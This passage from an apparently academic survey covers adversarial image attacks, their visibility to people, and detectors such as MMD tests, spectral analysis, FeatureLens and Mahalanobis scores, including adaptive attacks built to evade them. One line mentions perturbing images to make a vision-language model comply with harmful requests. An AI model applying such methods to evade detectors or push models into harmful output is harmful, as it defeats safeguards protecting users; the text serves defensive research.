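where f is the logit loss and the first term combines the colour differences of all pixels as L2 would.

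On 1,000 ImageNet-type images, with the largest search budget, the average L2 distortion rose from 0.92 to 1.22 and the largest single change from about 8 steps to 16, while the combined colour difference fell from 114 to 68. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern for smaller perturbations in their 2020 supplement, with L2 rising from 0.41 to 0.56 and the colour difference falling from 54 to 33.

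The attack minimises colour difference directly, so these figures show that the optimisation worked, but not that people saw less. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a CIEDE2000 difference below 1 is generally imperceptible, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. Spread evenly over a 299×299 image, a total of 114 is 0.38 per pixel and a total of 68 is 0.23, both well below 1. Any visible traces must therefore come from places where the change is concentrated. Zhao and colleagues say that the benefit may be small for small perturbations, and they recommend colour distance mainly for high-confidence attacks, whose perturbations are larger.

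### Structural and learned similarity

Colour distance treats each pixel separately, so it cannot take texture into account. The structural similarity index (SSIM) can, because it compares small windows of the two images. It multiplies a term for average brightness by terms for contrast and structure. In the usual version, the last two combine into

(2σ_xx′ + C) / (σ_x² + σ_x′² + C)

where σ_x² and σ_x′² are the variances of the two windows, σ_xx′ is their covariance and C is a small constant, normally 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose that an attacker adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. In a perfectly flat window, the expression drops from 1 to 0.5. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, it drops only to 0.99. An attack that penalises loss of SSIM will therefore push its changes into textured areas. Zhao and colleagues note the drawback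 that such attacks struggle with images that are mostly sky, ground or smooth artificial objects.

A learned distance replaces the hand-made formula with a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used one called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It runs both images through a network, rescales the internal activations so that no position or layer dominates, and joins them into one long list φ(x). The distance is

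d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

and their attack maximises

max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y} − Z(x′)_y − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The first two terms are the logit difference for an untargeted attack. The penalty is zero while the image stays within the perceptual limit ε and grows once the image exceeds that limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues limited the attacks so that they were about equally visible to people. A network they had trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet to resist L2 perturbations classified 41% of images correctly under an L2 attack, but only 0.5% under the LPIPS attack. The L2 limit excluded many changes that people would have been no more likely to notice than those it allowed.

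### Sparsity with local limits

Attacks that change very few pixels tend to leave bright, isolated dots. Croce and Hein address this by tying each pixel's permitted change to its surroundings. For a colour image, the new value of pixel i in channel j is

x′ᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢ σᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ, with λᵢ between −b and b

where b is a fixed limit. To get σᵢⱼ, they compute the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, do the same vertically, and take the square root of the smaller result. In a flat area both deviations are zero, so the pixel cannot change at all. On a straight vertical edge the vertical deviation is zero, so the pixel is again frozen. In a textured area where both are 0.09, σ is 0.3, and with b at 0.4 the pixel can get up to 12% brighter or darker. All three colour channels share the same λ, so the change affects brightness more than hue.

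In one example image, an unconstrained sparse attack changed 0.04% of the pixels, and the dots are obvious. An attack with the same cap on every pixel changed 2.7% and is still clearly visible. An attack with local limits also changed 2.7%, but the image looks untouched. The local limits make the attack less successful, however. An undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 2.2% when the attack could change up to 10 pixels freely, but only to 27.6% when it could change 100 pixels under the local limits.

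### Tests with people

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the distance they used, LPIPS, against 14,000 judgements by online workers on about 2,800 pairs of images. A worker saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the two were the same. When the images were identical, workers answered "different" 4.1% of the time. The pairs covered seven attacks at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for each combination of attack and strength correlated with the share of "different" answers at r = 0.94, much more closely than L2 distance did.

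*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reached the opposite conclusion about network-based distances. It found that the L3 distance approximated human judgements best, ahead of SSIM and well ahead of a distance between network activations. On the macaw image, participants first noticed scattered red dots at an activation distance of 1.8 and a projected gradient descent perturbation at 13.6. But the researchers computed that perturbation against the same network they used to measure the distance, and an attack on a network is bound to change its activations a lot, whether or not people can see the change. Laidlaw and colleagues got their best results by measuring with AlexNet, an older classifier and not the one under attack.

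The result also depends on whether a distance has to rank groups of images or individual ones. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 measures that compare a changed image with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM, and correlated their scores with human ratings image by image, separately for each of six attacks. The correlation for even the most consistent measure, TOPIQ, rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the attacks. A distance may therefore be good enough to set comparable limits for different attacks but of little use for predicting whether people will notice the change in a particular image.

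The six attacks had no Lp limit. Three recoloured images, and three altered them with diffusion models, which are image generators. Their designers had described such attacks as imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues recruited 346 participants, each of whom rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), one at a time and without the original next to them. To count as imperceptible, an attack's average rating had to be within 0.2 points of the average for real images. (Failing to find a significant difference would not have been enough, because a small study can easily miss one.)

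None of the six attacks scored close to the real images. The best, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real images in the same experiment, and it fooled the classifier on only 8% of images. Natural Color Fool fooled it on 92% but averaged −1.69, compared with 1.03 for the real images in its experiment. The classifier was adversarially trained, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary network would have required.

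Natural Color Fool nevertheless came first in a combined ranking on eight automated quality measures. Sample size may explain part of this. One of the measures, the Fréchet distance, tends to be higher for small sets of images, and Natural Color Fool had about 2,700 successful images while AdvPP had 241. The image-by-image correlations do not have this problem, so they are better evidence against using automated measures in place of people.

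Recent studies of limited perturbations give very different detection rates, partly because they asked people different questions. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to face photographs to stop others from using them to customise image generators. Its participants did no better than chance when the noise was limited to 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time when it was limited to 8/255.

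In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared clean images with versions that contained an adversarial patch. They identified the attacked image in 94.5% of pairs when the patch came from ordinary projected gradient descent, and in 4.2% when the patch's position and colours were chosen to make it hard to see. Participants could also answer that both images looked clean, so the rate could fall below the 50% that guessing would give if they had to pick one.

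*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compared four attacks at the same L-infinity limit of 16/255. Ten participants each looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. The participants had been told that half the images were clean, but all 40 were adversarial. Because they had to pick half the images, the rates had to average 50%, so they show how visible the attacks are relative to each other, not how often people would notice each one. The gap of more than 50 points between attacks at the same limit suggests that the limit does not control visibility.

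Attacks that alter lighting may also be hard for people to notice. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), each participant saw 25 original images and 25 from each of three attacks, for two seconds per image. Participants rated visible artefacts from 1 to 5 and found the attack that changes illumination less noticeable than the other two.

### Why printed attacks look smooth

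Attacks on physical objects have to keep working after printing, in changing light and through a camera. If one camera pixel covers several printed ones, it records their average, so a fine black-and-white pattern becomes plain grey and the attack is lost, while large areas of one colour survive. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *CBA* that cameras can barely capture the faint noise of ordinary digital attacks, which makes it useless in the physical world.

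Lian and colleagues designed printed backgrounds that hide aircraft from detection software in aerial images. Their attack minimises

L = L_obj + α · L_tv

where L_obj is the software's average confidence that it has found an object. L_tv is the total variation of the printed pattern p, a standard measure of roughness:

L_tv = Σ √( (p_{m+1,n} − p_{m,n})² + (p_{m,n+1} − p_{m,n})² )

The penalty adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. For a 100×100 black-and-white checkerboard, it comes to about 14,000. For a square of the same size that is half black and half white, it is 100, because only the pixels along the dividing line contribute. A gradual fade from black to white also scores 100. The penalty therefore favours big blocks and soft transitions, which is why many printed attacks consist of blurred, colourful blobs.

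Nothing in this loss keeps the pattern close to what was there before. Total variation measures only how neighbouring pixels differ within the pattern, so a bright orange square on a grey runway adds almost nothing to the loss. Attackers also have reason to make the pattern large, since Lian and colleagues observe that bigger patches are more effective. More recently, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimises the whole surface texture of a target in a simulator that reproduces changes in viewpoint and lighting, both of which can otherwise make a perturbation fail.

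### Invisible to people, obvious to a program

People can miss very fine patterns that programs detect, as with the faint borders on attacked MNIST digits. *ColorFool* (2020) notes that perturbations under tight size limits often contain high spatial frequencies that defences can detect.

People can also detect modified images better than a model does. When Fazlija and colleagues gave their rating task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it flagged only 29% of the AdvPP images and on average rated them closer to real than to modified. Human participants tended to rate them closer to modified.

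Reducing one trace can also strengthen another. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compared its own attack, which puts its changes into high frequencies, with Carlini-Wagner and with a faster version of the colour-distance attack by Zhao and colleagues. These are the results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet:

| Attack | Success rate | Colour difference | Low-frequency distortion |
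|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.3% | 152.5 | 0.67 |
| Colour distance | 98.8% | 90.6 | 1.59 |
| High frequency | 98.0% | 124.3 | 0.06 |

Optimising for colour cut the colour difference by 41% but more than doubled the distortion at low frequencies. The high-frequency attack left almost no low-frequency distortion, but it concentrated its changes at high frequencies, where *ColorFool* says defences already find perturbations.

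## Detectors that measure the image

The simplest detectors use only an image's pixels. They need no access to the classifier, so a defender can put one in front of any model. These detectors must find a difference between clean and attacked images that holds across many images, even though every perturbation is different.

### Classifiers trained to recognise attacks

The most direct approach is to train a network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained an ordinary classifier and attacked its training images with the fast gradient sign method. They then trained a second network to tell the original images from the attacked copies. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), this second network correctly labeled at least 99% of the clean test images and at least 99% of the attacked ones.

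Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier. They added an eleventh class for adversarial examples to the ten MNIST digit classes and retrained the network on a mixture of two-thirds clean and one-third attacked images. The retrained network assigned to the new class more than 99.7% of fast gradient sign examples and 84% of those from the saliency map attack, which changes only a few pixels. It also assigned 0.5% of clean digits to that class, and accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

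These detectors mostly learned the specific attack they were trained on. When Gong and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, it detected 99.97% of attacks at that size and all of the larger ones, but only 0.3% at ε = 0.01. They report that detection rates were always close to either 100% or zero. A detector trained on fast gradient sign examples also failed on saliency map examples, and vice versa, although training on both attacks raised the detection rate for each above 99%.

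Grosse and colleagues found that detection failed to transfer between two attacks in only one direction. After training on the saliency map attack, their network caught 97% of fast gradient sign examples at ε = 0.275, but after training on fast gradient sign, it caught only 10% of saliency map examples. A plausible reason is that the equal steps of the fast gradient sign method leave a very regular pattern, which a network can learn to detect without learning anything else.

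Carlini and Wagner retrained both detectors on examples from their own, stronger attack. On MNIST, the eleventh class caught 98.5% of new examples and the separate network caught 98%. On CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%. Even if half of all inputs were attacks, more than a third of the alarms would be false. (Neither detector held up on either dataset once the attack took it into account.)

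### Principal components and the borders of MNIST

Another detector, which uses principal component analysis, revealed one reason why MNIST is so much easier. The method finds the pattern, or component, along which the training images vary most, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. In photographs, the early components are broad patterns of light and dark, and the last ones are fine pixel-to-pixel patterns that clean images barely contain. Any image can then be written as a list of coefficients, one for each component.

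Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, divide each coefficient by its standard deviation across the training set, which is known as whitening:

z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

where x is the image minus the average training image, the columns of U are the components, and Σ holds the variance along each of them. Their detection statistic is the variance of the last entries of z, from the 700th of 784 on MNIST and from the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

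Dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation on clean images makes the statistic sensitive to small changes along components where clean images vary little. Suppose clean images have a standard deviation of 0.3 along one component and 0.001 along another. A perturbation that shifts both coefficients by 0.03 moves the first whitened coefficient by 0.1, which is too small to stand out, and the second by 30.

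The detection AUC was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet against the fast gradient sign method with changes of 10/255. Against an iterative attack with steps of 1/255, it was 100% on MNIST and between 92% and 93% on the other two datasets.

On MNIST, every fast gradient sign image had a statistic more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. This extreme separation came from the images' black border, where attacks leave faint traces of grey. The dataset's makers created the border by centring smaller pictures of digits on a larger grid. The last principal components consist mainly of these border pixels. The final 74 of the 784 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set, so whitening multiplies any trace of grey in the border by an enormous factor.

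On MNIST, the detector was therefore testing for non-black borders, and an attacker could probably evade it by leaving the border pixels unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to produce attacks with normal variance and mostly failed, but Carlini and Wagner succeeded by changing only the earlier principal components.

CIFAR-10 photographs have no empty border. When Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of each coefficient in clean CIFAR-10 images and in examples from their own attack, they found no detectable difference. This is consistent with the high AUCs that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported on the same dataset, because their attack moved every value by 10/255, which produces a much larger L2 distortion than the Carlini-Wagner attack usually needs. On CIFAR-10, the statistic probably responded to large, rough perturbations and missed small ones.

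### Testing a batch of images at once

A trace too faint to see in one image may still show up in a large set. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test takes two sets, one known to be clean and one under suspicion, and checks whether they could have come from the same distribution. It uses a kernel k, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

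where x and x′ are different clean images, and y and y′ are different images from the suspicious set. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To find out how far from zero is too far, the tester pools the images, splits them at random many times and recalculates the value for each split. If the real value is higher than 95% of the random ones, the test rejects the batch.

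Grosse and colleagues applied an MMD test directly to pixels. On MNIST, the test rejected the batch in all 200 repetitions with 50 fast gradient sign examples or 100 saliency map examples. Even with 500 examples, it did not detect an attack on a decision tree that changed one pixel on average.

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect the test to work. If adversarial examples had the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would label them correctly. It doesn't, so the distributions must differ, and a statistically consistent test will find any difference if it has enough samples. But the argument puts no limit on how many samples are enough. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, the test failed to reject a set of 100 adversarial MNIST examples. On CIFAR-10, it failed even with 10,000 examples, the size of the entire test set.

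The test also reacts to harmless changes. Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 between unaltered sets of MNIST images and 0.281 when one set contained fast gradient sign examples at ε = 0.07. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306. A rejection therefore means the batch differs from the reference images, which can happen without an attack.

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) made the batch test much more sensitive, but to do so they had to compare activations from the classifier's penultimate layer rather than pixels, which requires access to the network. They argue that MMD mainly detects a shift in the average, whereas attacks often change the activations' spread and stability.

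USAD measures these two properties separately. With the Gaussian kernel that Zhou and colleagues use, the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and the "variance discrepancy" is

VD = (V_clean − V_suspect)²

If the average similarity is 0.6 among the clean images and 0.4 in the suspicious batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6, and VD is 0.04. To measure stability, the test adds random noise to each image several times and records how the activations vary together. It then uses the MMD formula to compare these patterns between the two sets. The final statistic combines both measurements and accounts for the correlation between them.

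Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent at ε = 4/255, with a false alarm rate of 5%. With only 10 images per batch, USAD rejected every adversarial batch. SAMMD, an earlier MMD test that also uses the network's activations, rejected 29% of them.

They then built an adaptive attack that raises the classifier's loss while lowering USAD's own statistic. USAD still rejected 82% of batches of 10, 99.8% of batches of 20 and all batches of 30. When the variance discrepancy was used alone, an attack aimed at it cut the detection rate on batches of 10 from 100% to 19%. The USAD result is better evidence than a test using attacks that ignore the detector, but it comes from one attack, designed by the people who designed the detector.

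Every image in those batches was adversarial. When Zhou and colleagues mixed 10 ordinary attacks with 40 clean images, USAD rejected only 35% of the batches. Suppose again that one input in 10,000 is an attack. About one in 200 batches of 50 images would then contain an attack, usually just one, while about one clean batch in 20 would trigger a false alarm. Even if USAD caught every batch containing an attack, it would raise about ten false alarms for each one it caught. USAD is therefore better suited to detecting many attacks at once than an isolated one.

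### Frequency spectra

Other detectors judge one image at a time by its Fourier spectrum. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. For one colour channel X with N×N pixels, it is

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N)

where the sum runs over all pixel positions (m, n). Each F(l, k) is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of one wave and its phase gives the position of the crests. If a pattern slides across the image and wraps around at the edges, the phases change but the magnitudes do not. This helps a detector because perturbations fall in different places on different images but may have a similar texture.

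Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, gave the 3,072 magnitudes of each CIFAR-10 image to a logistic regression, a simple model that computes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability. They trained a separate detector for each attack, on about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images in all, with a fifth held back for testing. Three of the attacks had an L-infinity limit of 0.03, and the other two looked for the smallest L2 change. A second version of the detector used the phases of the network's feature maps, the grids of activations inside its layers. The AUCs were:

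| Attack | Magnitudes of the image | Phases of feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% | 92.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 56.1% | 93.3% |

The gap in the middle column follows from what the attacks optimise. A fixed-budget attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 has an L2 distortion of 1.66, about ten times the average that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on their own CIFAR-10 network for the easiest wrong class. Up to a constant factor, the squared magnitudes of a perturbation's Fourier spectrum add up to its squared L2 distortion, so a perturbation a tenth of the size has a hundredth of the energy in its spectrum. Perturbations from DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are hard to detect simply because they are small; neither attack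 is designed to hide its spectrum.

The feature maps help because a perturbation that is faint in the pixels must grow inside the network to change the label. The AUC for DeepFool was 62% with magnitudes from the first layers and 95% with magnitudes from the last layers. However, a detector that uses feature maps no longer works from the image alone.

Harder and colleagues also tested which frequencies were most useful for detecting attacks. For the iterative gradient sign attack, the lowest quarter of frequencies gave an AUC of 54% and the highest quarter gave 59%, but a single band in the middle gave 98%. They concluded that attacks leave traces mainly in the middle frequencies, contrary to the common view that perturbations are high-frequency noise.

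### What near-perfect detection of AutoAttack means

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to AutoAttack in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*. They used image magnitudes and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They report detection accuracies of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet at ε = 8/255.

These figures are true positive rates, so they don't count false alarms. Lorenz and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with precision. The last column below gives the false positive rate calculated from the true positive rate and F1 score, assuming that half of the test images were clean.

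| Dataset | ε | Attack success without detector | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 100% | 99.7% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 49.6% | 77.3% | 41% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 100% | 99.3% | 29% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 100% | 91.3% | 45% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 100% | 72.0% | 67% |
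| ImageNet | 1/255 | 99.9% | 56.3% | 55% |

On ImageNet, the detector flags well over a quarter of clean images even at the largest ε. At 2/255 it does little better than guessing, and at 1/255 it does no better, yet the attack still fools the classifier on practically every image. An attacker could therefore evade this detector by choosing a smaller ε, even without knowing that the detector exists. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack works on only half of the images at 1/255.

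AutoAttack also runs its four attacks in sequence, passing each one only the images on which the previous ones failed. Against an undefended network, the first attack, a version of projected gradient descent, probably succeeds on nearly every image. If so, the main result mostly concerns projected gradient descent at 8/255, which Harder and colleagues had already found easy to detect.

Lorenz and colleagues also ran the four attacks separately on CIFAR-10, with logistic regression as the detector. The F1 score was 94 for projected gradient descent with cross-entropy, 64 for the Square Attack and 60 for the minimum-distortion attack FAB. A detector that flagged every image would score 67 on a balanced test set. With feature maps, the score for FAB fell to 55. However, they used only the magnitudes of the feature maps, and phases had worked better against small perturbations in the CIFAR-10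 tests by Harder and colleagues.

### FeatureLens

A detector from December 2025 brings several of these measurements together. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, reduce each image to 51 numbers and pass them to a small classifier:

| Group | Number of features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 9 | Share of energy in the low, middle and high bands; strength of the high frequencies; shape of the spectrum, including its entropy (how evenly the energy is spread) |
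| Brightness gradient | 39 | Average, variation and entropy of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels; a 36-bin histogram of their directions |
| Edges and texture | 2 | Density of edges; average response to texture filters |
| Distribution | 1 | An MMD score for the image's distance from a set of clean images |

The "gradient" in the table is a property of the image and is unrelated to the gradient of the loss. Yang and colleagues tried three classifiers, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best overall.

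Three features contributed most to XGBoost's decisions: the share of energy in the middle frequencies, the entropy of the spectrum, and one of the 36 direction bins. The first fits well with what Harder and colleagues found. There is no obvious reason for attacks in general to favour one direction of brightness change, so the direction bin may reflect the attack software or how the images were prepared. Removing the 14 least useful features lowered performance by about 5%.

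XGBoost classified at least 99.5% of images correctly when it was trained and tested on the same attack. Its accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner attack was 99.7%, which is surprising given that Harder and colleagues got an AUC of 56.1% from image magnitudes. The extra features may explain some of the difference, but the two results are not directly comparable because the size of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation depends on the network, the images and κ.

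Yang and colleagues then trained on one attack and tested on another, the situation in which the early trained detectors had collapsed. They used the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%. XGBoost averaged about 95%, while two earlier detectors that analyse the network's response averaged no more than 86% from any training attack. (Yang and colleagues describe DAmageNet as reserved for testing but also report results for detectors trained on it.)

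The lowest accuracy, 86.2%, came from a small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner examples and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC was still 99.2%, so it almost always scored attacked images as more suspicious than clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Choosing the threshold from clean images alone, to give a fixed false positive rate, might recover much of the lost accuracy.

Perturbation size also affected detection when Yang and colleagues tested images that an attacker had perturbed to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Detection accuracy was 86.8% when perturbations were limited to 16/255 and 98.2% with no limit.

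They also offer a proof that attacked and clean images are linearly separable (divisible by a flat boundary) in the space of the 51 features. But the proof constructs a boundary only between one image and its attacked copy, in a direction that depends on that pair, and such a boundary exists between any two distinct points. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, which the proof does not establish. The proof also assumes that the attack moves the features by more than they normally vary, which an attacker could try to prevent.

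The attacks in these experiments all targeted a classifier or a vision-language model, and none took the 51 features into account. The results are strong evidence that the features separate adversarial images from clean ones across several attacks, but the experiments did not test whether detection withstands attacks designed to evade it. Eight years earlier, Carlini and Wagner had urged designers of new defences to run such adaptive attacks as a first step.

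## Detectors that measure the network's response

A perturbation too faint to find in the pixels may still show in the network's response. Checking the output takes the least computation, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that scores based on the output can miss attacks that produce a confident wrong label. Many detectors therefore examine the activations of hidden layers. Others disturb the image or the network slightly and check whether the prediction stays the same.

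### A second network that reads the hidden layers

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to one of the classifier's intermediate layers. They trained the classifier as usual, froze its weights and made an adversarial copy of every training image. They then trained the detector to distinguish the activations produced by the originals from those produced by the copies.

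Their measure, "detectability", is the detector's accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half attacked, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, detectability was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. The L-infinity limits ran from 1/255 to 4/255. Raising the limit generally fooled the classifier more often but also made the attack easier to detect. The detector worked best on a middle layer for the gradient attacks. It worked best on a later layer for DeepFool, which fits with *SpectralDefense*'s findings on feature maps.

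Like the pixel-based network that Gong and colleagues trained, this detector recognised perturbations larger than those it was trained on, but not smaller ones. Detectors also transferred unevenly between attacks. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was only 61% accurate against the L2 version of DeepFool, while one trained on the L-infinity version of DeepFool was at least 81% accurate against every attack tested. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly.

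In one ImageNet test, a detector trained and tested on the smallest perturbations from an iterative L2 attack did no better than chance. A detector trained on perturbations three times as large from the same attack was 78% accurate on the small ones, so they were detectable, but the first detector had not learned to detect them.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the CIFAR-10 detector and confirmed that it caught 99% of fast gradient sign and saliency map examples. Against their own attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. At those rates, if one input in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 3,500 would be real.

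Perturbation size probably explains part of the drop. The Carlini-Wagner examples had an average L2 distortion of 0.169. The smallest L-infinity limit that Metzen and colleagues used was 1/255, and changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives an L2 distortion of 0.22. Carlini and Wagner also found the detector difficult to train and very sensitive to its settings, so someone else might get a better result.

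A detector by Xin Li and Fuxin Li, which applies principal component analysis to hidden layers, showed a similar drop. Li and Li had reported that its first stage caught 80% of adversarial examples from an older attack on ImageNet, with no false positives. Against Carlini-Wagner examples, it caught 62% on MNIST with a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 40%.

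Metzen and colleagues did consider attackers who know about the detector. They gave the attacker a combined objective to maximise:

(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det

Here J_cls is the classifier's loss and J_det is the detector's loss on the attacked image. J_det is high when the detector classifies the image as clean. σ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to evading the detector. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4 and a limit of 1/255, detectability fell close to 50%, while the classifier's accuracy was still below 30%.

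They responded by training the detector on such attacks. In each training batch, they attacked each image with probability one half, using a σ drawn at random. They computed each attack afresh against the detector's current weights, so the detector had no fixed set of examples to memorise. After this training, detectability stayed above 70% at every σ. That is well above chance, but the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

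Metzen and colleagues suggest that a detector generalises only if attacks select consistently from the many possible perturbations. If so, high detectability may be due more to regularities in particular attack programs than to a property that all adversarial examples share.

### Whether the activations fit the label

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from clean images instead. If a classifier labels a picture of a dog "truck", the activations it produces should be unusual for a truck. Their detector measures this with a kernel density estimate:

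K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

where t is the predicted class, X_t is the set of training images of that class, the sum runs over every image s in that set, and φ gives the activations of the last hidden layer. The constant σ here sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A training image with identical activations contributes 1, one at distance σ contributes 0.37, and one at three times that distance contributes about 0.0001. The detector flags inputs with a low total. (The formula printed in Carlini and Wagner's evaluation lacks the minus sign, without which the most distant images would count most.)

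On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found that 70% of fast gradient sign examples and 92% of examples from the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack had a lower density than the original image. But when Carlini and Wagner used their L2 attack, the adversarial image had a higher density than its original 80% of the time. By this measure, a dog image altered to be labelled "truck" was usually more typical of trucks than the original was of dogs. The detector did catch their attack on MNIST.

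Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density can miss what is unusual about an adversarial image, because the image may have as many close neighbours as a clean one. They measure how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, and in m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^m. The growth rate therefore gives an estimate of the number of dimensions in which the neighbours are spread out:

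LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log( r_i / r_k ) ]

where r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest clean image and the sum runs over the k nearest. With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 1.4. If the distances are 3, 3.5 and 4, it is 7.1.

Clean images vary in relatively few ways, while a perturbation can change every pixel value independently, so Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have higher estimates of local intrinsic dimensionality. Their detector computes this estimate at every layer, using the 20 nearest neighbours among 100 clean images, and combines the results with logistic regression. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 98.9%, compared with 91.4% for kernel density. Its AUC was lower, at 82.4%, against a one-step gradient attack.

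The third method of this kind, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, uses the Mahalanobis distance. This rescales distances much as whitening does, so that a deviation counts for more in directions where clean images vary little. The score is

M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

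where f(x) is the activations, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ is here a covariance matrix that all classes share. The score is close to zero if the activations lie near the average of some class, and strongly negative if they are far from all of them. Lee and colleagues first nudge the image slightly in the direction that raises the score, which can widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. They then compute a score at several layers and learn how much weight to give each one.

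They compared the three approaches on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer residual network. Their version of the density detector also used the classifier's confidence. In each row of the table, the first AUC is for a detector trained on that row's attack, and the second is for one trained only on fast gradient sign examples.

| Attack | Density and confidence | Local dimensionality | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
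| Fast gradient sign | 81.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 82.3%, 16.2% | 96.3%, 95.4% | 99.6%, 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.1%, 76.8% | 88.5%, 71.9% | 91.6%, 78.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.9%, 56.3% | 82.2%, 77.5% | 95.8%, 93.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector performed best throughout, and its performance dropped little on attacks it had not been trained on, except for DeepFool. The density detector's AUC of 16.2% on iterative attacks means that it usually scored them as less suspicious than clean images.

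Results for the same detector vary widely between papers. Against Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, local dimensionality had an AUC of 98.9% in its designers' tests but 82.2% in tests by Lee and colleagues. Density did well in tests by Feinman and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, who both used 12-layer networks with about 83% to 85% accuracy on clean images. It did badly in tests on residual networks by Lee and colleagues and by Carlini and Wagner. The classifier may therefore matter as much as the attack, and a detector that works on one network needs to be tested again on another.

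### High-confidence attacks on the local dimensionality test

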